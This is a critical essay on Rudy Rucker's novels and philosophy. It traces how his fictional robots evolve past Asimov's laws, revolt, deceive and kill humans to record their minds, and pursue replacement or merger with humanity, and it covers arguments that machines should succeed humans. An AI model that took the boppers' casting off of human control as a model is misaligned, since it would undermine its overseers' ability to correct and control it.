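# Rudy Rucker on robot freedom and machines as humanity's successors

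## Rucker, Asimov's Three Laws and the robot revolt in Software

Rudy Rucker (born 1946) is an American mathematician, computer scientist and novelist, and one of the founders of cyberpunk, 1980s science fiction that mixed computers with drugs, crime and street life. He earned a doctorate in mathematical logic and taught mathematics for about a decade, including two years at Heidelberg, before San José State University in Silicon Valley hired him to teach computer science in 1986. In *New AI * Writer Bots * What is Reality?*, a June 2026 interview with David Gill, Rucker recalled that he knew nothing about computers when he arrived and learned the subject as he taught it. He stayed until 2004, and during those years he also worked for a time as a programmer at the software company Autodesk.

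*Software*, the novel in which Rucker's robots first throw off human control, is a logician's book. He wrote it around 1980 and published it in 1982, and it won the first Philip K. Dick Award. *The Ware Tetralogy* (Rucker, 2010) collects it with its three sequels, *Wetware*, *Freeware* and *Realware*, and Rucker released the whole text free.

Rucker's robots reject the three laws that Isaac Asimov built into the robots in his own stories from the 1940s on. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Because the laws are ranked, a robot will walk into a furnace if somebody tells it to, and its own interests never outweigh a human's.

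AI risk thinking is the view that AI systems beyond human control could disempower or kill humanity. People who hold this view want to ensure, before anyone builds such systems, that humans can control them or that they share human values. Rucker's robots, which he calls boppers, are what these people hope to prevent, and he made one of the boppers a hero.

### How the boppers evolve

The story opens in Florida in 2020. The government has run out of pension money and handed the state over to rioting old people, who live there rent-free on weekly food drops. Cobb Anderson, a once-famous robot designer, now seventy, sits on the beach with a bottle of sherry and waits for his cheap second-hand heart to fail. Cobb shares Rucker's birthday, March 22, which suggests that Rucker felt some kinship with him but doesn't make him Rucker's spokesman.

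In the 1970s, Cobb wanted to make a robot as intelligent as its maker, but by an argument he takes from the logician Kurt Gödel, no human could design one. In 1980 he decided to let the robots evolve instead. He began with thousands of simple AI programs inside ordinary computers. For fifteen years he put them through fitness tests, erased the weaker ones and every so often changed the survivors at random. He also let two programs merge, as a kind of sexual reproduction.

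In 1995 the experiment moved to the Moon. Ralph Numbers and twelve other robots, all able to build copies of themselves, were set free in the Sea of Tranquility, where the cold suits their superconducting circuits. From then on the robots managed their own breeding, under conditions that Cobb had set.

A bopper lives ten months, and in that time it has to build a new body, called a scion, to carry its software. Ralph has done this thirty-six times when the story begins. A bopper that dies without a scion ready is usually gone for good, and other boppers take the usable chips from its body. Parts are scarce, and boppers use chips as money as well as in their brains. Diggers tunnel for ore, factory workers etch circuits, and Ralph, who has an unusually interesting mind, makes a living by selling copies of his memories. Prices rise daily, including bus fares, and Rucker presents the inflation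 as another "environmental force to eliminate the weak".

The boppers also kept the practice of merging from the computer stage. Two boppers can "conjugate" by joining their processors with a cable and mixing their programs. Often one partner brings spare parts and the other brings a mind worth copying, so an attractive program spreads even if its owner is poor. Ralph gets such an offer on a bus from a machine that looks like a beauty-salon hair dryer.

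Mutation comes from the One, a console in a lunar crater under an arch that resembles a modern church. Cobb programmed every bopper with an unalterable command to plug into the One each month. Some boppers treat the visit as communion with the universe. Cobb, who built the One, describes it as a cosmic-ray counter that uses the pattern of clicks from the last day or so to flip scattered yeses and noes in the visitor's program. Every tenth session wipes the bopper's brain, which makes the scion necessary.

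All of Darwin's ingredients are present, and the resulting program is evolved in the strict sense, since nobody ever writes out its final form. Rucker admitted to Gill in 2026 that he had been hand-waving in these novels. Evolution is too slow to simulate on the scale required, he said, "although at first I didn't realize that". But the plot needs only the weaker and more plausible claim that there is no particular reason for obedience to survive a process that rewrites programs at random and keeps whatever reproduces.

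### The revolt of 2001

The robots' first designers had tried to build in Asimov's laws, and the army planned to use the machines as weapons, with a control centre at the Florida spaceport. In 2001, after an unusually long session at the One, Ralph found that he could refuse. He remembers his reaction as "Humans first and robots last? Forget it! No way!" Then he showed the other boppers how to reprogram themselves.

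Ralph's memory of the day includes no technical detail, but the logic is easy to reconstruct. Given enough robots and enough months, a scrambler that reaches every part of every program will alter whatever enforces obedience. The first escape depends on luck, but a robot that understands what has happened to it can then teach the others, which spreads the change much faster than inheritance could.

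When Ralph asks Cobb whether he knew that one particular robot would be able to disobey, Cobb answers that he didn't know which one, only that some bopper would break loose within a few years. He wanted it to happen: "I didn't want to father a race of slaves."

The government understandably considered this treason, since a man in a position of trust had let the army's robots become an independent population on the Moon. Cobb argued that nobody can control a randomly evolving process. The prosecutor, who asked for the death penalty, had a good reply, which Ralph repeats years later. Cobb *had* controlled the process in one respect, because the command to visit the One survived every mutation. He knew how to protect an instruction, but he used that knowledge to guarantee more mutation and left obedience unprotected. Cobb could have answered that "plug in once a month" is far simpler to protect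 than "never harm a human", but he doesn't, and he later admits that the prosecutor was right about what he intended.

The court's decision is less clear. In the novel, Cobb says that they couldn't prove anything, though he lost his job and his money. But a timeline in *Notes for FREEWARE*, Rucker's working notes for the third book, lists Cobb as convicted in 2001. The novel's version fits better with the old man on the beach, who is under a travel ban but otherwise free.

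The boppers describe their relations with humans in the language of slavery. Ralph thinks of most humans as "born slave drivers", and the boppers in general see every human as a thwarted Simon Legree, the brutal slave owner of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. They have replaced the old ranking with trade, so humans who want protection or obedience can pay for it. Ralph holds that the two races need each other "not as masters or slaves, but as equals". These are a robot's opinions, but Rucker gives them some support in his portrayal of Disky, the boppers' city, which may be as large as Manhattan and mixes building styles from primitive to baroque to not yet invented. Its inhabitants have no government. They invent their own bodies, run shops, flirt and get drunk on magnetic fields.

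As the characters describe it, humans lost mostly money and pride in the revolt. The boppers grow human organs in tanks and sell them to Earth at prices that people like Cobb can't afford. Mooney, a security man at the spaceport, complains, "If they weren't out of control, we wouldn't have to pay their prices." Nobody recalls 2001 as a massacre. Rucker chose to make the revolt easy to like, since a robot army that stops taking orders could have killed many people. It is hard to judge whether a revolt against built-in obedience is justified at all from a case in which the author has kept the harm to humans so small.

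### The big boppers

The contest for parts eventually does harm, first to the boppers themselves. By 2020 it has produced ten or fifteen giants, which grew by absorbing other boppers, software included. GAX is the chip factory, TEX runs the organ tanks, MEX is the museum, and BEX is the spaceship that links Earth and Moon.

GAX used to employ skilled boppers to design and etch his chips. Then he persuaded one of them to hand over its mind and live inside him, which gave him its skill without having to employ it. Now he has locked out the rest and runs the factory with remote-controlled bodies. Burchee, a locked-out worker and a friend of Ralph's, says, "Either he eats you up or you don't work." When two boppers without scions hammer on the door, a heavy disk of glass flies out of a flap in the wall and cuts them in half.

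Ralph at first defends the giants as a logical next step in bopper evolution. His position is hard to fault on his own principles, since he believes that only struggle has driven his people forward, and the big boppers are winning. The same struggle that broke the hold of Asimov's laws now threatens the anarchy that followed them. A group of tunnelling robots called diggers, led by one named Wagstaff, decides to take the big machines apart by force. epubBooks' *Software*, a bookseller's summary, uses the phrase "robot revolt" for this second war, between robots, and treats the first as background.

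The big boppers also collect human minds, partly because they value the information and partly because no bopper can write a program that behaves like a person. Recording a mind destroys the brain. On Earth they use a gang of killers, the Little Kidders, who believe they are eating their victims' brains for thrills. The gang's leader is secretly a robot, and he records the minds with a small laboratory in his chest. By the middle of the book the big boppers have a couple of hundred people on tape, and they use the bodies to seed the organ tanks.

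Cobb gets better treatment, up to a point. A robot double finds him on the beach and lies to him, promising immortality with tank-grown organs and drugs. On the Moon, a surgical machine opens his chest and removes his organs, while Ralph lifts out his brain and puts it into a device that slices and X-rays it to map the connections between neurons and read his memories, which in the novel are stored in molecules of RNA. StoryBundle's *The Ware Tetralogy*, a sales page, fairly describes the plot as one in which rebel robots "bring immortality to their human creator by eating his brain".

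By the time he lies down on the table, Cobb has worked out the truth and agreed to the transfer, because his heart is about to fail and he thinks it will work. He consents in a sense, but he is frightened and the boppers lured him there under false pretences. Ralph, the robot who freed the boppers, gets no warning. As soon as Ralph has finished with Cobb, the surgical machine jumps on him and takes his software too.

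Cobb wakes up in Florida in a strong new body with a door in its chest. Inside the door, the big boppers have scratched a letter calling the body a token of gratitude. The body has a menu of built-in programs, including one that makes him drunk in adjustable steps. His mind runs outside the body, on Mr. Frostee, a big bopper hidden in a refrigerated ice-cream truck. Mr. Frostee assures Cobb that he has free will, but also mentions being able to cut him off in an emergency. If the truck's cooling fails, Cobb dies. He feels as much himself as ever, and Rucker seems to accept that a person is a pattern that can move from one machine to another, but Cobb loses his independence in the move.

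### Robots, or anyone who won't be absorbed?

Mr. Frostee's goal is "a single great mind stretching from person to person all over the world", a fusion of humans and boppers that would succeed humanity. He is ready to murder to bring it about. In his view, simple beings merge into higher ones, which merge again, and so draw closer to the One.

Rucker doesn't simply favour robots in *Software*, since for most of the novel the story doesn't side with Mr. Frostee, the most powerful robot on Earth. Wagstaff, a digger robot, risks a fight with Ralph to keep an old man's brain intact. Another digger carries Sta-Hi, Mooney's drugged-out son, to air when he is suffocating on the Moon. Sta-Hi, partly by accident, blows up GAX with explosive that the boppers supplied. The alliances include both humans and robots, all of whom something larger wants to absorb. HiLobrow's *OMAC YOUR ENTHUSIASM (14)*,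 a critic's essay on the series, describes the series' subject as the liberation of digital sentience "and of sentience in general", which seems more accurate than any reading in which Rucker sides with one species.

Rucker doesn't idealise the small boppers. Most of the crowd that storms GAX has come to loot chips, which disgusts the diggers, who are trying to win a war. He also takes the case for merging seriously. Ralph, listening to every bopper on the Moon at once, feels them add up to one huge creature, like a vine groping for light. After his death, Cobb calls fusion the natural next step in evolution and blames the fear of it on cultural conditioning, to which Sta-Hi replies, "Imagine people that aren't people."

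Rucker himself holds something like the mystical part, so it can't be dismissed as a villain's rhetoric either. He told Gill in 2026 that "everything is conscious, and all is one". His quarrel with Mr. Frostee would have to be over the method, as Cobb's certainly is. Cobb tells the truck that mass murder "is not the way" and proposes using fraud instead of force: a religious cult would get people to volunteer for brain-taping by telling them that the machine sends souls to heaven. Cobb has already killed once by then. When Mooney held a gun to his head and promised to dismantle him, he set off the bomb in his own body. Shortly before, he had reflected that as a machine he probably had no right to a trial.

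The sympathy in *Software* is best summarized as support for individual freedom against any power that would absorb the individual, although the book's most likeable characters keep making deals with that power. After his father's funeral, Sta-Hi "still couldn't decide whose side he was on".

### Rucker on Asimov

When Gill asked him about Asimov's robots, Rucker said that they "were a start", and that his own boppers would utter "a hearty FU" to any three laws. He was describing how his characters would behave, not advising engineers, and he then praised the laws as "a nice gimmick for setting up stories". *Software* is an example, since its plot depends on there being laws to break.

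Rucker and Asimov once fell out over dialogue. Rucker had joked in an interview with the writer Charles Platt that when someone explains something in an Asimov book, the listener asks the professor to please go on, whereas his own characters say "Screw that" and suggest doing something else. Asimov was angry and wrote a magazine column against "this Rucker person, whoever he is". Rucker sent an apology and got a very nice note back. He couldn't tell Gill where to find the column, so the story relies on his memory. He remembers Asimov as jovial, a genius and "a little uncool".

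Rucker said he learned to write robots from Robert Sheckley, a humorist whose machines and aliens were funny and humane. He likes robots that curse, take drugs in the form of crooked electrical waveforms, and change the subject "six times in one sentence". In *Software* (1982), robots like these already filled a saloon in Disky, lurching around a big electromagnet.

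## Machine life after its escape: Wetware, The Hacker and the Ants, and Postsingular

*Wetware* (1988) opens in 2030, after the boppers have lost the city of Disky. When the giants began to lose their war with the smaller robots, they switched off the city's defences and called in the humans. Humans took the city in 2022 and renamed it Einstein. The surviving boppers live a few miles away in the Nest, a cavern at the bottom of a mile-deep shaft. Humans shoot at any bopper they find outside a trade hall, and the boppers have hidden bombs all over Einstein to deter an attack on the Nest.

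On Earth the law restricts artificial intelligence, and the big computers still in service are "asimovs", with the Three Laws coded into their circuits in order of priority. Rucker shows his view of this arrangement through a Louisville riverboat with three robot bartenders, built to look like old-time black servants. The operators had tried human bartenders, but liberals felt guilty when they saw a talented person in such a job. So Willy Taze, a young programmer and Cobb Anderson's grandson, was hired to make the robots polite "but clearly unfit for any better job". Willy despises the work. He is secretly upgrading the riverboat's computer and hopes to remove its slave controls, because he believes that once computers are smart "they should be free".

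### Berenice's plan

Berenice is a gold and silver bopper, shaped like a woman, who learned her English from the stories of Edgar Allan Poe. She works at the tanks where boppers grow human bodies and organs for sale, and she longs to live on Earth in a flesh body. She and her fellow workers have tried and failed to load bopper programs into the blank brains of full-grown clones. Her next idea is to start from a fertilized egg that holds a compressed bopper program alongside its human DNA, so that every cell division will copy both.

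One of her colleagues finds a way to store the program on the spare genes of a large virus, where it survives from one generation to the next. They still need something that will uncoil human proteins without breaking them. A small-time dealer from Einstein supplies it when he trades Berenice a sample of merge, a drug that temporarily melts the user's body. Couples take it together in a tub. With merge, the tank workers can make a meatbop, a flesh being whose genetic material carries robot software. A male meatbop's sperm have two tails, one for the human inheritance and one for the software.

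The boppers also need a womb for their plan, so they send a "meatie", a man steered by a small robot that they have put in his skull in place of part of his right brain. He finds Della Taze, a relative of Cobb's by marriage, lying melted in her tub. He beats her lover to death and implants the embryo in her without her consent.

Berenice thinks it is wrong for one brain to control many bodies, and she is horrified when another bopper boasts that he could run a whole city of humans this way. But she calls the existing meaties "a necessary evil" and uses one. So the boppers, who describe their own past as slavery, keep slaves themselves. They also treat their own poor badly. In the Nest, Cobb, whom Berenice has revived in a new robot body, meets an old box on treads that can't afford to rebuild itself. It begs him not to kill it for its chips. A worn-out digger then tries to break the box open,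 and a third robot tries to tear off one of the digger's arms.

Della gives birth after nine days, on New Year's Eve. The boy, Manchile, grows about a year a day and seems to know how to talk without being taught. On the twelfth night he kills the family dog and roasts it in the backyard, and Della throws him out. By January 20 he is a handsome man in a tuxedo. He tells Willy that he has made ten women pregnant in a week and means to start a religion, based on the idea that all is one, to make humans more receptive to union with the boppers. When Willy laughs at the religion, Manchile looks worried. He says the boppers programmed most of what he knows and could have been wrong, since they live two miles under the Moon's surface.

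Berenice has also planned Manchile's death. He is to announce the new faith and then arrange his own assassination, like a second Christ, while his children multiply. But the plan goes wrong, and ISDN, the communications company that runs many of the asimovs, retaliates by releasing chipmold, a genetically altered organism that destroys the boppers. Rucker's timeline for the series lists "Boppers exterminated" under 2031. The retaliation wipes out a whole people and does far more harm than Ralph Numbers's revolt, in which humans lost mostly money and pride.

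### Replacement or merger?

The boppers who revive Cobb disagree about their goal. Loki, a spidery black robot who helps Berenice, is angry about the loss of Disky and says they want to beat humans at their own game "and outbreed them into extinction". Berenice says meatbops "will be of an equal humanity", and she describes the sequence from human to bopper to meatbop as a zigzag in evolution. Cobb asks whether they want his help to take Earth from the human race. He finds the scheme both charming and alarming, and later, on a bopper drug, he decides he wants to make peace between the two sides.

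The biology supports Berenice, because Manchile's children mix his inheritance with their mothers', so human genes would continue in every generation. But the speed at which his descendants could multiply supports Loki. If half of the children are sons, each son fathers ten children as Manchile did, and a generation takes a month, his descendants would pass eight billion in a little over a year, provided they could find enough mothers. People without bopper software would become a minority with little time to understand what was happening.

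*Wetware* describes a merger that would in effect be a replacement, and Della's case shows that the boppers were ready to impose it by force. The boppers have real grievances, since humans took their city, shoot them on sight and keep their relatives as slaves. But none of this justifies what they do to Della or her lover, and when Berenice talks of a reborn Earth, she makes no allowance for anyone who would rather not take part.

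Neither side gets the future it wanted. The chipmold kills the boppers and also infects the smart plastic they used as skin, which comes alive as a new race, the moldies. The moldies combine the organic and the artificial, as Berenice had hoped to do. But Rucker has this successor race arise by accident, which fits his preference for evolution over planning and spares him from deciding whether Berenice deserved to win.

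### The moldies

In Rucker's timeline, the Moldie Citizenship Act passes in 2038, seven years after the boppers die. The act is the closest the series comes to a political settlement, and it passes between the events of *Wetware* and those of *Freeware* (1997), which takes place mainly in 2053. Sta-Hi Mooney, the drugged-out young man of *Software*, is a United States senator by 2038. He wins re-election that year and loses his seat in 2044.

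Even as citizens, the moldies aren't respectable. They smell like strong cheese, and humans who have sex with them are known as "cheeseballs". In an early sketch for *Freeware*, Rucker imagined two moldies, Monique and Ouish, who clean motel rooms and sell sex to the guests to afford to reproduce. He compared them to Mexican maids. They are poor workers with a legal claim to freedom, neither enslaved nor ruling the Earth.

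The moldies' minds can also be invaded. In *Freeware*, aliens arrive as cosmic rays carrying software that can unpack itself inside a moldie. In Rucker's notes, this happens to Wendy, Sta-Hi's wife, whose personality lives in a moldie she wears as a cloak. She runs the code "by accident and against her will" and an alien begins to speak through her. Cosmic rays had helped free the boppers in *Software* by scrambling their programs, but here they carry an alien program that takes over.

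By *Realware* (2000), humans and moldies live side by side. In Rucker's (2005) outline in *Notes for REALWARE*, Cobb's old mind is in a moldie body. He flies a young woman down from the Moon, goes to a funeral and looks around Earth with no apparent plan to conquer it. Other moldies deal drugs from a ship in San Francisco. The story ends with a double wedding. Doctorow (2012), in *#cc10 Featured Content*, described the machines of the series as "rising to contend with humanity for dominance of the Earth". That description fits Loki reasonably well, but by the last book humans and machines mostly coexist.

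### Breeding robots in Silicon Valley

*The Hacker and the Ants* (1994) is closer to Rucker's own life. He calls this kind of fiction transreal, meaning that he adds something fantastic to real people and events. In a table of his transreal novels, he matched the book's hero, Jerzy Rugby, to himself between 1986 and 1992, when he moved to Silicon Valley and worked at Autodesk.

Rucker got the Autodesk job through John Walker, a co-founder of the company, whom he met in 1987 at a gathering called Hackers. Rucker had been experimenting with cellular automata, grids of simple cells that change step by step according to the state of their neighbours, and he needed a special circuit board to run them fast. Rucker (2023) recalls in *The Roaring Twenties* that Walker wrote a program in a few days that did the board's work, then hired him to help publish the result as *CA Lab*. Autodesk eventually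 laid Rucker off. He had enjoyed being around Walker so much that he based Jerzy's brilliant and eccentric boss, Roger Coolidge, on him.

Jerzy works for GoMotion, a company that started with kits for a self-driving dune buggy and is now developing a household robot. In extracts printed in Rucker's *Gnarly Rantings about the Hacker and the Ants* (1996), Jerzy calls this the Great Work and compares it to building the medieval cathedrals. His aim is "to create a new form of life", one that lives in machines people can see moving around.

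He does most of the work in virtual reality, where a robot can fail without breaking anything. He can run variants of its program in a simulated home, keep those that cope best and breed the next batch from them. But real parts have nicks, vibrations and stray voltages that the virtual physics leaves out, and some designs fail catastrophically as soon as the company's machinist builds them. This is a practical limit on evolving software in simulation, because selection can only favour what the simulation tests for.

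Jerzy shares his apartment with Studly, an advanced prototype robot. Studly doesn't reliably obey, whatever safeguards GoMotion gave him. When Jerzy is in trouble and calls him a stupid piece of shit for being slow to help, Studly explains that he had to analyse seventeen garbled cries before he could make out the word "help", then returns the insult. Jerzy guesses that the robot has gone over to the ants, and Studly answers, "The ants mean you no harm."

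### What the ants do

The ants are self-copying programs that look and behave like insects in cyberspace. Roger has apparently let them into Jerzy's equipment, and according to the summary in Kirkus Reviews' *The Hacker and the Ants*, Studly releases them into the world's television system, which promptly crashes. Jerzy is blamed and faces charges that include treason, as Cobb did after the bopper revolt, though Cobb had meant to free his robots. GoMotion fires Jerzy, and a rival firm, West West, pays for his bail and his lawyer until he has perfected its robot, then drops him. The ants occupy large parts of cyberspace, mutate rapidly, build robots of their own and turn on their creator.

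Rucker clearly enjoys the ants as a form of life. In one extract, Jerzy shrinks until he can crawl through a pinhole that rounding errors in the geometry have left in the corner of a virtual room. On the other side, a crowd of ants touch feelers with the ant he came with. They chirp in surprise when they notice him, and he stops to explain which parts of an ant's body scrape together to make the sound.

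But their escape is hard to read as a liberation. Ralph Numbers discovered that he could refuse an order and taught others to do the same, whereas Studly seems to have exchanged one master for another. At first the ants are a nuisance to most people, who have to live without television, which Rucker treats as something of a joke. The ants become a threat when they get bodies. Rucker punishes Roger, who set the Great Work loose. By the end ants have cut up his face, and he lies at the bottom of an elevator shaft, apparently dead. Jerzy, the hacker, gets away from the Great Work and comes out of jail with a new girlfriend and no robots or ants in his life.

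In Walker's (1994) own epilogue to *The Hacker and the Ants*, Roger has faked his death with theatrical makeup and a practice grenade and is living in Switzerland under another name. He explains to his wife over the phone that digital television chips held more than 98 percent of the world's computing power, so releasing the ants onto them made the ants evolve 100 million times faster than they could have in GoMotion's lab.

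Roger wants the evolved software for twenty small, self-directing Moon rovers. GoMotion will offer them to the European Space Agency for less than half what the agency plans to spend on one remote-controlled machine. Once someone lands a suitable factory, the rovers can reproduce and evolve on their own. Roger believes that the universe produced humans "to pass the torch of life" to a species that can go where they can't, and he asks whether that wasn't worth a week without TV.

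Roger argues here that machines should succeed humans as their heirs, and he does so more directly than anyone in the extracts from Rucker's novel. Rucker, whose own boppers began as self-copying robots on the Moon, has cheerfully described the epilogue as a triumph for Walker's character. But Walker wrote the speech, and it reverses an ending in which Roger's experiment destroyed him.

Roger also worries about safety. He sent Jerzy to West West because he feared that the rival robot, without good software, would be strong and fast enough to make "a hell of an axe murderer". His concern seems to be that a murder would destroy the market for home robots and bring in government regulation. He shows no such caution about the ants, which he releases on the whole world without asking anybody.

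### The machines that eat the Earth

In *Postsingular* (2007), Rucker imagined a machine takeover that he clearly didn't want. The title refers to the Singularity, the supposed moment when computers become smarter than humans and technology races ahead. According to io9's *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker*, he used to mock the idea but came round to it because it opened up many stories. *Postsingular* began as "Chu and the Nants", which he wrote in eight days in September 2005, according to the log in his *Postsingular Writing Notes* (Rucker, 2007). A week earlier he had finished a review of Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, a novel in which posthuman minds turn whole planets into computers.

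Nants are microscopic machines that make copies of themselves from whatever they touch. They first turn Mars into a shell around the sun, and then they start on Earth. They record the structure of everything they take apart, including people, and use the atoms to make more computing machinery. The recordings go into a simulation called Vearth, short for virtual Earth, which is supposed to hold everyone and everything the nants have destroyed. Vearth needs only part of the new machinery's power, so the rest is free for grander thoughts than human ones.

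An engineer, Ond Lutter, stops the nants with the help of his autistic son, Chu, who memorizes a long string of code before they absorb him. The code works because the nants compute reversibly, as Boing Boing (2007) notes in its review. A reversible program keeps enough information to undo every step, whereas an ordinary program discards information as it runs, so nobody can work back from its result to its starting point. Chu's code makes the nants run backwards until they have restored the planet and its people.

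Rucker treats the reversal as a rescue, which counts strongly against the nants. If life in Vearth were as good as life on Earth, undoing it would be pointless or even cruel. Publishers Weekly's review of *Postsingular* describes the heroes as trying to save Earth from "digitized doom", and Rucker took their side in an essay, likening turning an inhabited planet into a simulation to filling in wetlands to build a mall. In *Software*, Mr. Frostee had offered a similar bargain, with minds recorded and bodies used for parts. Cobb half believed in that bargain, but Rucker gives the nants' version much less credit.

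The nants, however, are carrying out a human's plan, not rebelling. Gizmodo's *Postsingular Is Rudy Rucker's Wildest Ride Yet* calls them self-aware but adds that their maker, Jeff Luty, programmed them to strip the world. Rucker could therefore condemn them without retracting his defense of robots that refuse orders. The episode does show that he doesn't welcome every world in which machines prevail, and that he cares about the bodies, animals and places that a recording would replace.

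Ond then releases his own machines, called orphids. They cover every surface on Earth without eating it, form an intelligent network and connect to human brains, so that people can look up almost anything and see it in three dimensions. Gizmodo mentions Ond's fear that Luty or someone else will try again, while Unglue.it, a free ebook site, says he released the orphids because he couldn't resist. Like Luty, Ond changes everyone's life on his own judgement, but this time people keep their bodies and their planet.

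Luty is still a threat, and so is the Big Pig, an artificial intelligence that always wants more memory. Ond, Chu and their friends look for a magic harp that can unroll a hidden eighth dimension and release limitless computing power, which would remove the main reason for grinding up a planet to get it.

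## Rucker in his own voice, from Gödel to language models

While Rucker was writing *Software* in Heidelberg, he was also working on his nonfiction book *Infinity and the Mind* (Rucker, 1982). In it, he proposed letting self-copying machines evolve on the Moon, much as Cobb Anderson does in the novel. He meant this to answer a logical puzzle about how a machine could ever equal a human mathematician if no human could design such a machine.

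### What Gödel's theorem rules out

The puzzle comes from Kurt Gödel, whom Rucker got to know in the 1970s. Gödel wrote that the human mind can't mechanize all its mathematical intuitions, but that a machine equal to those intuitions might still exist. Somebody might even find it, though nobody could prove that it was equal. Rucker set out to explain how these claims could all be true.

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, and logicians can treat any computer program as one. A formal system T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and Con(T) is the statement that T is consistent. According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if T has a finite description, is consistent and can handle basic arithmetic, then T cannot prove Con(T).

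The proof uses a sentence G(T) that amounts to "T cannot prove this sentence". If T is consistent, then G(T) is true and T can't prove it. T is strong enough to reproduce that reasoning, so it can prove that Con(T) implies G(T). If T could also prove Con(T), it could prove G(T), which is impossible.

Suppose someone writes down a system K that captures everything humans know about mathematics and how they reason about it. Gödel believed that mathematical objects are real and that people perceive them reliably, so anyone who understood K would see that it was consistent. K can't prove its own consistency, so it leaves out something that humans know. Suppose instead that a machine R matches human intuition exactly. R can't prove its own consistency, so humans can't prove it either. Rucker concluded that humans could never understand R's program well enough to recognize R as their equal.

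R could still exist if it didn't need a designer who understood it. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how a machine could build copies of itself, and Rucker added mutation and competition for parts so that the machines would evolve. A robot mathematician on the Moon could print out its own program for human visitors, but they wouldn't be able to understand it.

The argument assumes that human mathematical intuition never goes wrong. A program that imitated real mathematicians, mistakes included, might well be inconsistent, and then the theorem wouldn't apply to it. So Gödel's theorem limits what people can know about a perfect mathematician, but it doesn't rule out a team of programmers writing a humanlike mind.

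### Lucas, Penrose and Rucker's mistake

The philosopher J. R. Lucas used the same theorem to argue that no machine can equal a human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in the 1990s. Lucas held that if a machine's output is very much like a person's, a reasonable person who spends time with it will see that it states only mathematical truths and is therefore consistent. The machine can't prove its own consistency, so the person knows something the machine can't prove.

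In a technical note at the back of the 1982 book, Rucker replied that the number encoding such a machine's program would be too complicated for any human to name in a lifetime. Nobody could therefore formulate the statement that the machine was consistent, let alone assert it. In a 1995 preface he called his treatment of the subject definitive.

He took the reply back in the preface to the 2005 edition. He had found the mistake in 2002, in conversations with the philosophers Leon Horsten and Mark van Atten at Leuven. By then he had taught computer science for years and could describe what he called a mind recipe. In the recipe, a million random programs evolve for a billion generations and are scored on quizzes about a fixed list of books and films, on games, and on their rankings of one another. The random numbers come from a fixed formula that starts from 1946, the year of Rucker's birth,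 so anyone who follows the recipe will get exactly the same program. The recipe therefore serves as a name for that program. It fits in a paragraph, while the program itself might be a neural network with 100 trillion finely adjusted connection weights.

Rucker now answered Lucas with a reply that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had published in 1960. Watching a machine talk sense for a while doesn't justify saying that it will never contradict itself. Rucker compared this to sharing a house for fifteen years with someone who seems perfectly sane and then one day goes insane.

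Putnam's reply is good, but the mind recipe weakens Rucker's original argument too. The recipe is itself a program that a person could write, though people would lack a proof that the resulting mind was sound. Yet in *Shirley Interview*, an email exchange with the novelist John Shirley, Rucker (2023) still said that Gödel's theorem makes it formally impossible to code a human-equivalent mind. His 2005 preface supports only the more modest claim that people could not prove such a mind sound.

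### Mirrors and rocks

Rucker once agreed with Lucas. In *Can Robots See God?*, an essay for the website Edge, he recalled that as a logic student in the 1970s he hoped to perfect the argument that no program could fully emulate a human mind. He had a gut feeling that people can reflect on themselves without end, knowing that they know that they know, and that in mystical moments they seem to be in contact with some higher mind. He felt sure that no machine could do either, though he had never touched a computer.

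Rucker must have changed his mind much earlier than he describes in the essay, where the change comes after three decades had turned him into a Silicon Valley computer scientist. He wrote in the 1982 book that by the time he last spoke to Gödel, in March 1977, he had begun to think that a machine which mimicked all human behaviour would lack nothing. He seems to have reached this view through logic and mysticism, before he had much to do with computers.

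In a brief passage on self-awareness in the Edge essay, Rucker argues that two facing mirrors produce an endless regress and that a programmer can put the same kind of pattern into code. This shows that self-reference is easy to produce, but nobody thinks a pair of mirrors is aware of anything. Rucker gave Shirley a better account, taken from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. An AI could keep a running model of the world that includes itself, rate its interactions with the things around it, and then form a picture of itself having those reactions. Rucker calls the ratings "feelings" and the process of watching oneself have them "consciousness".

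As for mystical experience, Rucker concluded that any physical object must be equally capable of enlightenment. This is close to hylozoism, the doctrine that all matter is in some sense alive, and to panpsychism, the doctrine that everything has a mind. He argued for a similar view in 1982. He thought that if a person's organs, even the brain, were replaced one at a time, and the memories were then swapped for others, a bare feeling of "I am" would remain. Because everyone describes this feeling in the same words, he saw nothing individual in it and no reason to deny it to a rock or a sheet of paper.

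A sceptic could reply that the subtraction might leave nothing. In the 2005 preface, Rucker conceded that he had been "somewhat disingenuous" about this step, and that a person's core consciousness more realistically depends on brain activity. Rucker (2012), in *Collected Essays*, called himself a panpsychist and a hylozoist, but added that he held these views partly to see how they felt and to get novels out of them.

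Rucker's hylozoism gives robots little claim to good treatment. In Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Rudy Rucker*, the interviewer, Byron Reese, asked whether it would be acceptable to take a jackhammer to a person, as we do to a rock, if the two are no different. Rucker answered that the rock doesn't care. He said that humans look after one another because they are a family of "meat people", and that consciousness doesn't really come into it.

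But if everything is conscious, consciousness can't be what entitles a robot to freedom, and if care depends on kinship, a machine made of chips doesn't qualify for it. Rucker did say in the same interview that using biological computers would be almost like having slaves, "and that's not a good thing", but his objection was that they would be biological. Ralph Numbers has a stronger case for freedom in the novel than he would have under this view.

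### Freedom without free will

Alan Turing proved that no general method exists for predicting what an arbitrary program will do. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram, a friend of Rucker's, goes further and holds that many natural processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn their outcome is to run every step. Rucker gave Reese the example of an artillery shell. A beginner in physics can calculate where it will land by assuming that it follows a parabola. Including air friction turns the calculation into a simulation, and Rucker said that for most natural processes a simulation won't run appreciably faster than the event.

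Rucker accepts Wolfram's view that everything is deterministic computation. He told Reese that people who think they choose independently of the laws of physics are mistaken. People are unpredictable, he said, as a really good AI program would be, and "unpredictability's enough".

The young Rucker told Gödel that he could refute any theory of his behaviour by learning it and doing the opposite. Gödel replied that a correct theory could exist, but no mischievous person would ever learn of it. Rucker reports that on another occasion Gödel said people could know exactly what they were going to do and still be free, since nobody deliberately does the opposite of what they want.

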